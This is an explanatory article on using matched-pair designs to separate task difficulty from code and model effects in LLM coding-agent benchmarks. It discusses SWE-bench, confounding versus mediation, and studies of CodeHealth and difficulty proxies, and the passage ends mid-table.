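# Matched-pair designs for separating task difficulty from other causes in LLM agent evaluations

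## Why task difficulty distorts comparisons

In a matched-pair design, the researcher compares pairs of observations chosen to differ in the property under study but to be alike in whatever else might affect the result. Medicine and the social sciences have long used such designs, mostly for questions that randomized experiments couldn't settle. Evaluators of AI agents have a similar problem. When an agent fails to fix a bug, the bug may have been hard, the surrounding code may be messy, or the model may be weak, and a failure rate alone doesn't separate these causes.

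### Agents, tasks and scores

An agent is a large language model (LLM) together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and prompts and runs the loop in which it acts. Some papers call the scaffold a framework or a harness. In a coding agent, the model requests an action, such as opening a file or editing a line. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the output, and the model then chooses its next action. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of these actions and outputs.

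*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes two agents' attempts to fix the same bug in the web framework Django, which makes a number-formatting function lose precision. A one-line change fixes it. Both agents used the same scaffold, SWE-agent. The one running Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and succeeded after 37 actions. The one running GPT-4 found the right file, edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed after 36 actions. Because both agents had the same task, its difficulty can't account for the difference in outcome.

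That bug comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (code changes that developers propose to a project) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix, and dropped any candidate that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

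For each task, the agent receives the issue text and the repository (the project's whole codebase just before the fix). It does not see the reference patch (the human-written fix, which many papers call the gold patch) or the tests used to grade its work. On average, the issue text is 195 words long and the codebase has 438,000 lines, but the reference patch adds or deletes only 32.8 lines, so much of the work is finding where to edit.

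Scoring is all or nothing. The evaluator applies the agent's patch to the codebase and runs two sets of tests: those that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after. If every test passes, the agent has resolved the task, even if its patch looks nothing like the human fix. The resolve rate is the share of tasks the agent resolves.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill, such as an issue text too vague to act on or a test that rejects correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks for such problems. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed. The developers also estimated how long each fix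 would take to work out and write, which gives every task a human difficulty label.

By late 2026 the benchmark no longer separates the best models. Vals AI has archived its leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), as saturated, with Claude Opus 5 in first place at 97.0% as of September 1.

### Difficulty as a confounder

Difficulty here means anything about a task that makes agents in general more likely to fail it, including faulty tests as well as intellectual depth. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from this screened set that the model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue text, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

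For a model of middling strength, difficulty moves the score a great deal. On Vals AI's leaderboard GPT 5 resolved 84% of the tasks with a human estimate under 15 minutes, 65% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 26% of those between one and four hours. (Claude Opus 5 managed 98%, 97% and 90%, so for the strongest models the label has lost most of its grip.)

AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified*, a Stanford lab's table of results for 134 agents on the 500 tasks, comes with a statistical model that gives each agent a number for ability, θ, and each task a number for difficulty, z. The chance that an agent resolves a task is σ(θ − z), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The lab fitted the model to 80% of the results and tested it on the other 20%. Given one success and one failure picked at random from that 20%, the model assigns the success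 the higher probability about 94% of the time. Some of this accuracy comes from differences in ability, which are large among the 134 agents. Still, the model predicts well from two numbers, without using any information about the code or the run, so any further property has to improve on its predictions.

The signal is that further property, whose effect or predictive value a researcher wants to study. A code signal is a property of the codebase, such as tangled structure, where functions depend on one another across many files and a change in one place breaks something elsewhere. A model signal is a property of the model, the agent or its run, such as trajectory length.

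A confounder is a variable that influences both the signal (or which tasks carry it) and the outcome, and so creates a misleading association between them. Difficulty can confound either kind of signal, but its effect on trajectory length is better documented. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail more often on them, so long runs are associated with failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for each of 19 agents. When they compared different agents on the same task, however, the successful runs were longer on average, though this comparison also introduces differences between the agents. Someone who knows nothing about the task can still treat a long run as a bad sign, but much of the association between length and failure comes from task difficulty.

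Difficult changes may fall in the tangled parts of a project more often than in the clean parts. Agents would then do worse in tangled code even if the tangling itself had no effect on their performance.

Researchers can't measure a task's difficulty directly, so they use a difficulty proxy, an observable measure that stands in for it. The usual proxies are the estimated time a human would need and patch size, which is the number of lines added and deleted in the reference patch. The two tend to agree. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports averages of 5, 14 and 50 changed lines in the three main time bands. A matched pair is two observations that are alike on chosen variables but differ in the signal. Here, a pair would be two tasks with reference patches of about the same size, one in tangled code and one in clean code.

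### An invented example with 200 tasks

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one agent attempts 200 tasks, 100 in clean code and 100 in tangled code. The researcher sorts the tasks into small and large by patch size and counts how many the agent resolved.

| | Clean code | Tangled code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 49 of 70 (70%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 points |
| Large patch | 12 of 30 (40%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 10 points |
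| All tasks | 61 of 100 (61%) | 39 of 100 (39%) | 22 points |

The agent does 10 percentage points worse on tangled code among both small-patch and large-patch tasks, but the gap in the bottom row is 22 points.

The other 12 points come from the mix of tasks. Clean code has 70 small-patch tasks and tangled code has 30. To take that difference away, keep the agent's success rates in tangled code as they are and give tangled code the task mix of clean code. Seventy small-patch tasks at 60% yield 42 successes, and 30 large-patch tasks at 30% yield 9, for a total of 51. So the raw gap splits in two:

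61 − 39 = (61 − 51) + (51 − 39) = 10 + 12

The 12 points are the product of two differences. The share of small-patch tasks is 40 points lower in tangled code, and the agent's success rate is 30 points higher on small-patch tasks than on large-patch ones, so 0.40 × 30 = 12. If either difference were zero, this part of the gap would disappear. Even if tangle had no effect, so that the success rates in tangled code were the same 70% and 40% as in clean code, the agent would resolve only 49 of the 100 tangled tasks (21 small and 28 large). A researcher who compared only the totals in the bottom row, 61% and 49%, might well look for a mechanism by which tangle lowers the success rate.

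Matched pairs also give the 10-point difference. The design pairs each small-patch task in tangled code with a randomly chosen small-patch task in clean code, then pairs large-patch tasks the same way until no more pairs can be formed. This gives 30 pairs of each kind. On average, the clean-code tasks in these 60 pairs produce 21 + 12 = 33 successes (55%), and the tangled-code tasks produce 18 + 9 = 27 (45%). The other 80 of the 200 tasks have no match and are excluded.

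These numbers are tidier than real ones would be, because the gap is the same at both patch sizes. If it had been 15 points for small patches and 5 for large ones, the adjusted gap would depend on which mix of tasks was used as weights. It would be 12 points with the clean code's mix and 8 with the tangled code's, and each figure would be correct for its own mix.

More seriously, the 12 points are entirely a distortion only if tangled code did not itself make the patches larger. If it did, patch size is partly a mediator, a variable through which tangled code produces some of its effect, and some of the 12 points are part of that effect.

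OpenAI used the same kind of split on real results when it released SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, with its best scaffold, resolved 16% of tasks on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened one. An easier mix of tasks could have produced some of that rise, so OpenAI compared resolve rates within each band of estimated time. Between the original benchmark and SWE-bench Lite, an earlier 300-task subset, the rates within bands appeared not to change, as expected when only the mix shifts. On SWE-bench Verified the rates rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which held the most tasks. Removing impossible tasks from every band can produce that pattern, but a shift toward easier bands can't.

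### What matching has to assume

The idea comes from the statistics of observational studies, a field William Cochran established. Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum worked out much of its theory of matching. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, retells a 1968 example of Cochran's in which age distorts a comparison as patch size does above. The data covered American men who smoked, and the cigarette smokers were younger on the whole than the cigar and pipe smokers. Cochran divided the men into nine age groups and compared death rates within each. Averaged over the groups, the rates were about 50% higher among the cigarette smokers. The raw figures lead to nearly the opposite conclusion.

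A matched comparison gives the effect of the signal only if, among tasks that are equal on the matched variables, the presence of the signal is unrelated to anything else that affects success. Statisticians call this assumption "no hidden bias" or "unconfoundedness".

The formal version, which Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, sets out, imagines two outcomes for every task. Let Y(1) be the result the agent would get if the code were tangled and Y(0) the result it would get on the same task if the code were clean. Only one of the two ever happens. Let T record which it is (1 for tangled, 0 for clean), and let X stand for the matched variables, here just patch size. The assumption is that T is independent of the pair Y(0), Y(1) given X:

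T ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1)) | X

Stuart adds a second condition, 0 < P(T = 1 | X) < 1, which means that at every patch size a task must have some chance of being in tangled code and some chance of being in clean code. If every patch above 200 lines fell in tangled code, matching could not show how the agent would do in clean code on tasks with patches that large.

A randomized experiment satisfies the first condition by design, because random assignment is unrelated to how hard a task is. Parts of Django became tangled through their history rather than by random assignment, and the same history may have left those parts with vaguer bug reports or stricter tests. If the small-patch tasks in tangled code also have vaguer issue texts, the 10-point gap in the example includes the effect of that vagueness. Matching on patch size removes this effect only to the extent that vagueness and patch size are correlated.

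Stuart points out that matching on a measured variable also controls for unmeasured ones to the extent that they correlate with it, so the assumption that the remaining differences are harmless is often more plausible than it first sounds. But Stuart also warns that matching generally performs poorly when it uses only a few "predictors of convenience", the variables that happen to be available. Patch size is one of these, since anyone can count it from the reference patch. Researchers who match only on patch size need some further reason to believe that the remaining differences are harmless.

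Claims about a model signal, such as run length, are often predictive rather than causal. One such claim is that long runs fail more often than short ones on equally hard tasks. Testing it with pairs matched on patch size still requires assuming that any remaining difference in difficulty is unrelated to run length. If the longer run in each pair tends to be on the slightly harder task, length will predict failure within pairs simply because it tracks the difficulty that patch size missed.

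Matching on several sensible variables can still give a misleading result, as an example in Rosenbaum's *Observational Studies* (2002) shows. In 1976, Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling matched each of 100 patients with advanced cancer who had received vitamin C to ten earlier patients of the same age, sex, primary cancer site and tumor type. They found that the treated patients survived about four times as long. A later randomized trial at the Mayo Clinic found no sign that vitamin C prolonged survival.

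## Deciding what a pair must hold fixed

Whether the two members of a pair should have patches of equal size depends on what the researcher wants to know. A project's maintainer may want to know whether tangled code makes an agent fail more often before spending a month cleaning up a module. Every consequence of the tangling matters to that decision, including any extra lines that each fix will need. A developer of agents may instead want to know whether tangled code makes the model more likely to fail even when the fix is short. Pairs with patches of equal size suit the developer's question, but they can badly mislead the maintainer because they leave out the effect of the extra lines.

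If someone only wants a warning sign that a run is going wrong, not to find its cause, the pair should match on whatever that person already knows when the warning would come.

### Four kinds of pair

A researcher can make two tasks roughly equal in difficulty by matching them on a proxy for difficulty, or can use the same task twice and let the agent, the run or the code differ.

| Kind of pair | What it fixes | What still varies | Signals it can isolate |
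|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks matched on proxies | The agent, and the chosen proxies, such as patch size or estimated time | Residual difficulty (the difference in difficulty that remains after matching), and often the project | Code signals, and model signals that vary between runs, provided residual difficulty is unrelated to them |
| Different agents on one task | The issue text, the codebase and the tests | Model, scaffold, settings and chance | Model signals, but no code signals, since both agents work on the same code |
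| Repeated runs of one agent on one task | The task and the agent | Chance, and whatever the agent does differently because of it | Signals in the run itself, such as testing before editing |
| Two versions of the code under one task | The request, the intended behavior and the agent | The code property under study, anything else the rewrite changed, and chance | Code signals |

Only pairs of different tasks depend on a difficulty proxy. Researchers still use such pairs because they can form them from existing benchmark results, usually with a matching algorithm, without rewriting a codebase.

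Mehtiyev and Assunção's two comparisons of run length show the trade-off. Fixing the agent left task difficulty as a confounder, while fixing the task removed that problem but left the differences between agents.

Pairs of agents work best when the two share either the model or the scaffold. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a study that compared the OpenHands scaffold running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Prometheus scaffold running DeepSeek-V3. Because both components differed, either could have caused any difference in behavior. Choosing two agents with similar scores doesn't solve this. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 trajectories, reports that agents with nearly the same results work in reproducibly different ways.

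Repeated runs also remove the differences between agents, but they still aren't an experiment on the agent's behavior. An unlucky search early in a run can lead the agent both to skip the tests and to fail, so that skipping the tests predicts failure without causing it.

Studying a code signal with the task held fixed requires producing a second version of the code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) pairs repositories that behave alike but differ in cleanliness.

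### Two roles for patch size

Pairs of different tasks raise the question of which variables to match on. Whether patch size belongs among them depends on why tangled code and large patches go together. Let an arrow mean "influences". In one story, large jobs happen to land in tangled code more often, perhaps because the oldest modules attract both:

tangled code ← size of the job → failure

The size of the job is a confounder here. Patch size is a proxy for it, so matching on patch size removes some or all of the bias it causes.

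In the other story, tangled code makes the same request take more lines. Renaming a setting means one edit in a clean project and a dozen in a project that has copied the setting everywhere:

tangled code → patch size → failure

Patch size is now a mediator. Tangled code may also cause failures in a way unrelated to patch size, for example by hiding the place that needs the edit. Matching on patch size removes the effect that passes through patch size and leaves only this other effect.

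*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) classifies variables by whether adjusting for them moves an estimate closer to the true effect or further from it. A common cause of the signal and the outcome is a good control, while a mediator is a bad one if the researcher wants the total effect. Adjusting for a variable that reflects a mediator introduces some of the same bias. Matching on a human estimate of how long a fix takes therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the estimate includes any time added by tangles in the existing code.

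### Total and direct effects

The total effect of tangled code is the change in the success rate when the code is tangled instead of clean and everything that follows from the tangling is free to follow. The direct effect is the change when the code is tangled but each patch keeps the size it would have had in clean code. In symbols, let M(0) and M(1) be a task's patch size in clean and in tangled code, and let Y(t, m) be the agent's result with code in state t and a patch of size m. Writing E for the average over tasks:

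total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The invented example with 200 tasks shows the difference if its success rates stay the same but the 100 clean tasks and the 100 tangled tasks are now the same 100 requests, made once in clean code and once in tangled code. In clean code, 70 of the requests need a small patch and 30 need a large one. Tangling the code turns 40 of the small patches into large ones, which leaves 30 small and 70 large.

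The total effect is now the whole raw gap, a loss of 22 points. The direct effect is the loss of 10 points that would remain if each patch had kept its clean-code size. The other 12 points come from the larger patches.

A comparison matched on patch size still gives 10 points. That was the whole effect in the original story, but here it is less than half, so a maintainer who relied on the matched figure would undervalue the cleanup.

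No statistical test on these results can distinguish the two explanations. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) makes the general point that analysts measure both confounding and mediation by how much an association changes when they add a third variable to the analysis, and that only reasoning about causes can tell them apart.

Software engineers have argued for some twenty years about whether to control for the size of a class (a unit of object-oriented code). Tahir, Bennin and colleagues recount the debate in *Does class size matter?* (2021). In 2001, El Emam and colleagues found that most of the associations they studied between code metrics and defects disappeared once they controlled for class size, and they recommended always controlling for it. Evanco objected in 2003 that adding size could make the model incoherent. Tahir and colleagues then tested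 seven metrics on 23 systems. Size consistently accounted for part of the association with defects for only one metric, the number of other classes a class is coupled to. For the others, the result varied by system. They call this role of size mediation and note that earlier work called it confounding.

### When matching creates a difference

Patch size can reflect both the size of the job and the state of the code. Matching on it can then create an apparent effect where none exists, which is worse than hiding part of a real one. Suppose the extra lines in tangled code are harmless repetition, and the agent resolves 70% of small jobs and 40% of large jobs in either kind of code. Tangling has no effect, and the agent resolves 61 of the 100 requests in both kinds of code.

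If we match on patch size, the agent resolves 70% of small patches in both clean and tangled code. The 30 large patches in clean code are all large jobs, and the agent resolves 40% of them. The 70 large patches in tangled code include 30 large jobs and 40 small jobs that needed large patches only because the code was tangled. The agent resolves 12 of the large jobs and 28 of the small ones, or 57% overall. Among large patches, tangled code therefore seems to raise the resolve rate by 17 points.

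The diagram for this case is:

tangled code → patch size ← size of the job → failure

A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. It introduces no bias unless pairs are matched on it, which makes its two causes depend on each other. For example, if two patches are equally long and tangling lengthened one of them, that one probably began as a smaller job. Matching on patch size therefore gives the direct effect only if jobs with equally long patches are otherwise equally hard.

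Even without a collider, matching on a mediator can make an effect look larger rather than smaller. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting shrinks the estimate if the route through the mediator pushes the outcome the same way as the remaining routes. If the two push in opposite directions, adjusting exaggerates the effect or reverses its sign. In their simulated data, more education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, but by 13 after adjustment for smoking, because education also reduces smoking. Matching on patch size could similarly overstate the harm from tangled code, because a fix may be shorter in a project that keeps everything in one enormous function than in a tidy project.

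For the maintainer's question, it is better to match on a variable that the state of the code can't have changed, such as the number of separate behaviors requested in the issue. If no such variable exists, it is safer to report both the matched and unmatched differences and state the causal assumptions behind each.

### Matching on what the run produced

The reference patch exists before the agent starts, but the size of the agent's own patch depends on how the run went. In the Django example, the human fix was one line, yet GPT-4 edited the file repeatedly. Matching on the amount of editing would pair that run with a competent run on a much larger task.

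tangled code → size of the agent's patch ← quality of the run → failure

The same collider problem arises when patch length depends on the quality of the run rather than the size of the job. Suppose tangled code forces even a good run to write a long patch, while in clean code only confused runs write long ones. Pairs with equally long patches then compare good runs in tangled code with confused runs in clean code, so the tangling looks harmless or even useful. Matching on the number of steps or tokens used carries the same risk, as does dropping runs that crashed or hit a limit.

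Prediction is an exception. A reviewer with a finished patch may want to know whether, among patches of the same length, those from runs without any testing fail more often. The reviewer already knows the length, so matching on it is right, but the comparison doesn't show what caused the failures.

Studies of human programmers have the same problem. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues hired six professional developers to do the same three tasks on Java systems that different companies had built to one specification. They recorded the time spent on each file and related it to 12 code smells, patterns in source code that suggest bad design. After they adjusted for file size and the number of changes a developer made to the file, none of the smells predicted extra effort.

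They used the number of changes as an indicator of the quality of the work. But developers make those changes during the task, so if smelly code forces them to redo work, adjusting for the changes removes part of that harm from the estimate. This adjustment probably didn't decide the result. When the regression adjusted only for file size, only one of the 12 smells still predicted extra effort (p = 0.041), and one such result among 12 is weak evidence. Their conclusion therefore depends mostly on the adjustment for file size. Whether that adjustment is right is also the main difficulty in a recent study of agents.

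### CodeHealth and the cost of reviewing code

CodeHealth is the company CodeScene's 1-to-10 score for a source file, based on the code smells its software detects. Higher scores mean healthier code. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents use fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) when reviewing and fixing healthier code.

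They discarded the results of two pilots because the first did not hold pull request size fixed and the second did not hold the repository fixed. In the first, with 21 pull requests, healthier code went with far fewer reviewer tokens (r = −0.68), but the healthy pull requests were small, so the health score was in effect a measure of size. In the second, with 37 pull requests, the correlation vanished, but 12 of the 13 unhealthy ones came from a single repository.

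For the main study they drew 465 merged pull requests, all written by coding agents, from 246 repositories. They crossed three bands of CodeHealth with three bands of pull-request size, aimed for 56 pull requests in each of the nine cells, and limited how many could come from any one repository. Four review agents and one fix agent then processed every pull request, once with each of three models. The regression, which they fitted separately for each model, was:

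log(tokens) ~ health + log(footprint) + language + (1|repo)

The sign ~ means that the terms on the right predict the quantity on the left. Health is the average CodeHealth of the files the pull request touches, weighted by the lines changed in each. Footprint is the number of changed lines. The last term gives each repository its own baseline, so that high token use across a whole repository isn't mistaken for an effect of bad code. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient β on health means that tokens change by 100(e^β − 1) percent for each additional CodeHealth point. For example, a β of −0.036 is a drop of 3.5%.

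| Model | Fewer tokens per CodeHealth point (95% interval) | β for health | β with file size added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.1% (3.4 to 8.6) | −0.062 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4.8% (1.4 to 8.1) | −0.049 | −0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% (0.1 to 6.8) | −0.036 | +0.018 |

The researchers registered their criterion for success before any pull request had gone through the whole pipeline. All three coefficients had to be negative, and at least two of the three intervals had to exclude zero. The results met this criterion. The model predicts savings of 22% to 35% for a typical healthy pull request (score 9.7) compared with a typical unhealthy one of the same size (score 2.8).

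The Qwen result depends on including runs that hit a safety limit. In 103 of its pull requests, the limit stopped at least one review agent, nearly always because the agent was stuck in a loop. Without those pull requests, β shrinks to −0.026 and its interval includes zero. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because a looping review is part of the cost. That was the right choice, since excluding them would have selected pull requests by how their runs turned out.

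They also report that CodeHealth had no relation to pull-request size, and conclude that size doesn't mediate the effect. This doesn't follow, because a sample with equal numbers in all nine cells shows almost no relation between the two variables, whatever the relation is on GitHub. Seven cells reached their target, and the unhealthy cells for medium and large pull requests stopped at 33 and 40. The result confirms that the sampling worked, and it supports the claim that size doesn't explain the token difference *within this sample*. It can't show whether bad code makes pull requests larger. If bad code does, the 3.5% to 6.1% is a direct effect and understates the total.

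### File size as mediator or confounder

The regression holds the number of changed lines fixed but not the length of the files that contain them. The median file has 2,146 lines in the unhealthy band and 128 in the healthy one. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues added file length to the regression, the association with CodeHealth disappeared for all three models, with every new interval including zero (last column of the table).

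They read this as mediation:

bad structure → long files → more tokens

The second arrow is convincing. Their reading tool returns at most 500 lines per call, so finding the relevant context in a long file can take more calls, and the review agents did take more turns on unhealthy code without writing more comments. But a confounder would need that arrow too:

low CodeHealth ← long files → more tokens

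The two readings differ on why length and CodeHealth are related, and the paper gives two arguments about this. The first is that lines of code are an input to CodeHealth and that several of its smells, such as overlong methods, grow with size. This weakens the paper's own position, because if length lowers the score by definition, the arrow runs from length to score, as in the confounder diagram.

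They also argue that long files mostly result from bad design, since breaking a file into coherent units removes code smells and shortens the file. That would make length a mediator of bad structure's effects. The argument is plausible, but they state it as a belief and have no data on how the files grew. They concede that generated code, data tables and large test files can be long without being badly designed, and that their sample can't separate these from the rest.

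Sjøberg and colleagues had found much the same pattern with human developers but interpreted it the other way. They treated file size as the more basic property, so a smell counted only if it had an effect beyond that of size. Later evidence hasn't settled the question for human developers either. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, still finds the independent effect of smells on measured effort inconsistent after accounting for code size and the amount of change.

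So far, the data support only the claim that long files cost agents more to review and that files with low CodeHealth scores tend to be long. We don't yet know whether bad structure raises the cost of review at a given length, because CodeHealth and the logarithm of file length correlate at about −0.7 in this sample and few files are both long and healthy.

An experiment could decide it. Take long, badly structured files and prepare four versions of each:

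- the original
- one split into shorter files with the smells left in
- one with the smells removed and the length kept
- one with both changes

The same review agents then review the same change in every version. If token use falls only when the files get shorter, structure has no direct effect. It could still have an indirect effect by making files shorter. To test this, researchers can ask developers to improve the structure of similar files, without mentioning length, and measure how much the files shrink. Substantial shrinkage would support the view that structure reduces token use through length. If the files stay long, a team could get the whole saving by splitting files without improving the structure of the code inside them.

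Markus Borg, the second author, has a conflict of interest here because he works for CodeScene, which also provided access to the scoring tool. Registration left the authors little room to pick a favorable main analysis, and they published the file-size result although it weakens their case. But they chose to call that result mediation only after registration, and this interpretation is more favorable to the metric.

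### CodeHealth when files are about the same size

An earlier study with two CodeScene authors limited differences in size by sampling only programs between 60 and 120 lines long. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, that is, to improve the code without changing what it does. They counted a refactoring as broken if the program then failed its tests.

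Five mid-sized open-weight models broke healthy files (CodeHealth 9 or above) 9 to 15 percentage points less often than unhealthy ones. Qwen3-Coder, the most reliable of the five, broke 19% of the healthy files and 28% of the unhealthy ones. The differences were not statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.7 points) or for the agent Claude Code (1.4 points), which the researchers ran on only 1,000 files.

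The only control for size in these break rates is the 60-to-120-line window. A separate regression for the five mid-sized models also includes line count and a measure of how predictable the code is to the model. In that regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in CodeHealth (about 0.65 points) still raised the odds of passing the tests by 20% to 40%. So for code of nearly constant length, CodeHealth provides some information about these models' failures, but decision trees built on the same three variables separated broken from unbroken refactorings only slightly better than chance.

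This doesn't contradict the token study. Each of the five models received the whole file in its prompt, so none had to search through a long file, and the outcome was correctness rather than token use.

Healthy and unhealthy solutions could differ in problem difficulty as well as length. Harder contest problems may call for more convoluted code and also come with tests that are easier to break. Borg and colleagues didn't match on the problem. Their source dataset contains more than 12 million solutions, so they could probably have paired a healthy and an unhealthy solution to the same problem, with the same tests for both.

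## Choosing a measure of task difficulty

Unlike contest problems, most bugs in a benchmark have one fix in one codebase. To pair two different bugs, the researcher needs a numerical measure of how hard each one is. Patch size is a common choice, but there are at least six other measures.

### The candidates

A hunk is a separate edited block within a patch.

| Measure | How to compute it | Earliest available | What it leaves out |
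|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | Add up the lines that the reference patch adds and deletes | Once a human fix exists | The search for the right place to edit |
| Files and hunks | Count them in the reference patch | Once a human fix exists | How hard each edit is |
| Scatter | Measure the gaps between hunks, or how evenly the changed lines fall across files | Once a human fix exists | How hard each edit is |
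| Repository size | Count the files, folders or bytes before the fix | Before the run | Differences between tasks in one repository |
| Failing-to-passing tests | Run the tests before and after the reference patch and count those that start to pass | Once a fix and tests exist | How strict each test is |
| Human time estimate | Ask developers how long the fix would take | After they have reviewed the task | Trouble that agents have and people don't |
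| Other agents' results | Take the failure rate, or fit a statistical model | After several agents have run | Why the task is hard |

A researcher who analyzes finished benchmark runs can use any of these. A warning system used during live work has only the issue text and the repository, because nobody has written the fix yet. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) similarly rank sources of information by availability in *Agent Psychometrics*: everyone has the problem statement, an agent can explore the repository, benchmark designers have the tests, and only some benchmarks publish the solution.

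The table leaves out the agent's step count. It rises with difficulty, but matching on it carries the collider risk described earlier.

Measures of the reference patch describe the fix but not how hard the bug is to find. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents have to find bugs in a repository as well as fix them, and the model Sol 5.6 resolves 2.9%. On a subset of 684 bugs, it resolves 75.3% when the prompt includes text from the original issue reports. The reports mostly help the model find the bugs and don't make the fixes any shorter.

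An agent can also fail a task that needs only a tiny fix because it doesn't find the right place to edit. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes a one-line fix that annotators estimated would take under 15 minutes, but the model edited a different time-zone function and failed. Mehtiyev and Assunção found tasks that looked easy but that no agent solved.

File counts are less useful on SWE-bench Verified because they barely vary there. According to *SWE-Journey* (2026), its average reference patch touches 1.25 files and changes 14 lines, compared with 5.07 files and 170 lines on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Patch size also varies with the type of task. In *RealSWE* (2026), reference patches average 187 lines for feature requests and 82 for bug fixes, and every model resolves fewer of the feature requests. In a sample that mixes the two types, an apparent effect of size may therefore be partly an effect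 of type.

*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) scores each task as files + hunks + lines/10, so a one-file fix with two hunks and 20 changed lines scores 5. The average score is 7.1 for its Python tasks, 19.2 for Java and 47.6 for C++, and the best bug-fixing rate falls as the average score rises (68.9%, 31.2% and 19.6%). This is weak support for the formula, because it comes from only three languages, which differ in much besides patch size.

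Human time estimates include the time a person would spend on the search. In *PatchRecall* (2026), agents' failure rates rise from 3.1% for fixes estimated to take under 15 minutes to 12.3%, 42.9% and 66.7% in the three longer bands. But the bands are wide, and they predict failure much less well for the strongest current models.

### What 258,000 trajectories show

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) is the largest study of these measures. Al-Haque and Johnson used CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of about 258,000 trajectories on 51,000 tasks. All the trajectories came from one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, with at most 100 steps per run and eight runs per task. They dropped tasks whose patch format didn't fit or whose repository they couldn't trace, which left 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, with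 an average of 4.8 runs per task. The agent solved 49.8% of these tasks in every run, 32.5% in none, and 17.7% in some but not all.

The study computed 63 properties of each task: 18 of the reference patch, 14 of the repository and 31 of the prompt's wording. It then removed nine that nearly duplicated others. One of the nine was the total number of changed lines, which is the sum of lines added and lines deleted, so the study tests those two counts but not their total.

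They trained models on 80% of the tasks to predict whether at least one run would succeed, and tested them on the other 20%. They report the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one (0.5 is guessing). Random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, each reached 0.863. Logistic regression reached 0.750, so the relation between these properties and success is far from linear. The table shows how XGBoost did with fewer properties. The last column is for a second prediction, the share of runs that succeed.

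| Properties used | AUROC | Variance explained in the share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | 0.599 | 2.5% |
| Repository | 0.839 | 35.0% |
| Reference patch | 0.846 | 37.5% |
| Patch and repository | 0.861 | 40.1% |
| All 54 | 0.863 | 40.6% |

To compare single properties, they used SHAP values, which divide each prediction into a contribution from every property. Lines deleted, number of hunks and the average gap between hunks contributed the most, together making up 29% of the total. High values of each lowered the predicted chance of success. Lines deleted shifted the log-odds of success by 0.406 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.5. The highest-ranked repository property, the number of top-level folders, shifted the log-odds by 0.153, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.17.

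Al-Haque and Johnson's ranking puts the number of deleted lines first, fragmentation second, and repository scale some way behind, although their summary attributes difficulty largely to fragmentation and repository scale. Matching on total patch size therefore loses information. A fix that adds 40 lines in one block has the same patch size as one that replaces 20 lines across eight blocks, but the second is probably harder.

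The repository result is less secure than its 0.839 suggests, because the data were split at random by task. With about 29 tasks per repository, most test tasks probably share a repository with some training tasks. Fourteen measurements are enough to identify a repository, so XGBoost could have learned that the agent does badly in a particular project, even if repository size doesn't make tasks harder. Splitting the data by repository would have tested this.

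The patch result also has a weakness. About four-fifths of the tasks come from SWE-Smith, which creates bugs by automatically breaking working code. For these tasks, the reference patch undoes a machine-made change, and the number of lines it deletes may partly reflect the kind of change.

Prompt wording matters more than the table suggests for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one wording property was among the five largest contributors to the prediction for 70.3% of tasks with a near-average prediction, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tasks and 6.8% of the hardest. Outcomes are least certain on medium-difficulty tasks, so pairs of them are the most likely to end with one success and one failure. Two such tasks with similar patches may still differ in how clearly the issue is written.

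### Longer patches are not always harder

Three smaller benchmarks show how much the relation between size and success varies.

| Benchmark | Short patches | Middle | Long patches |
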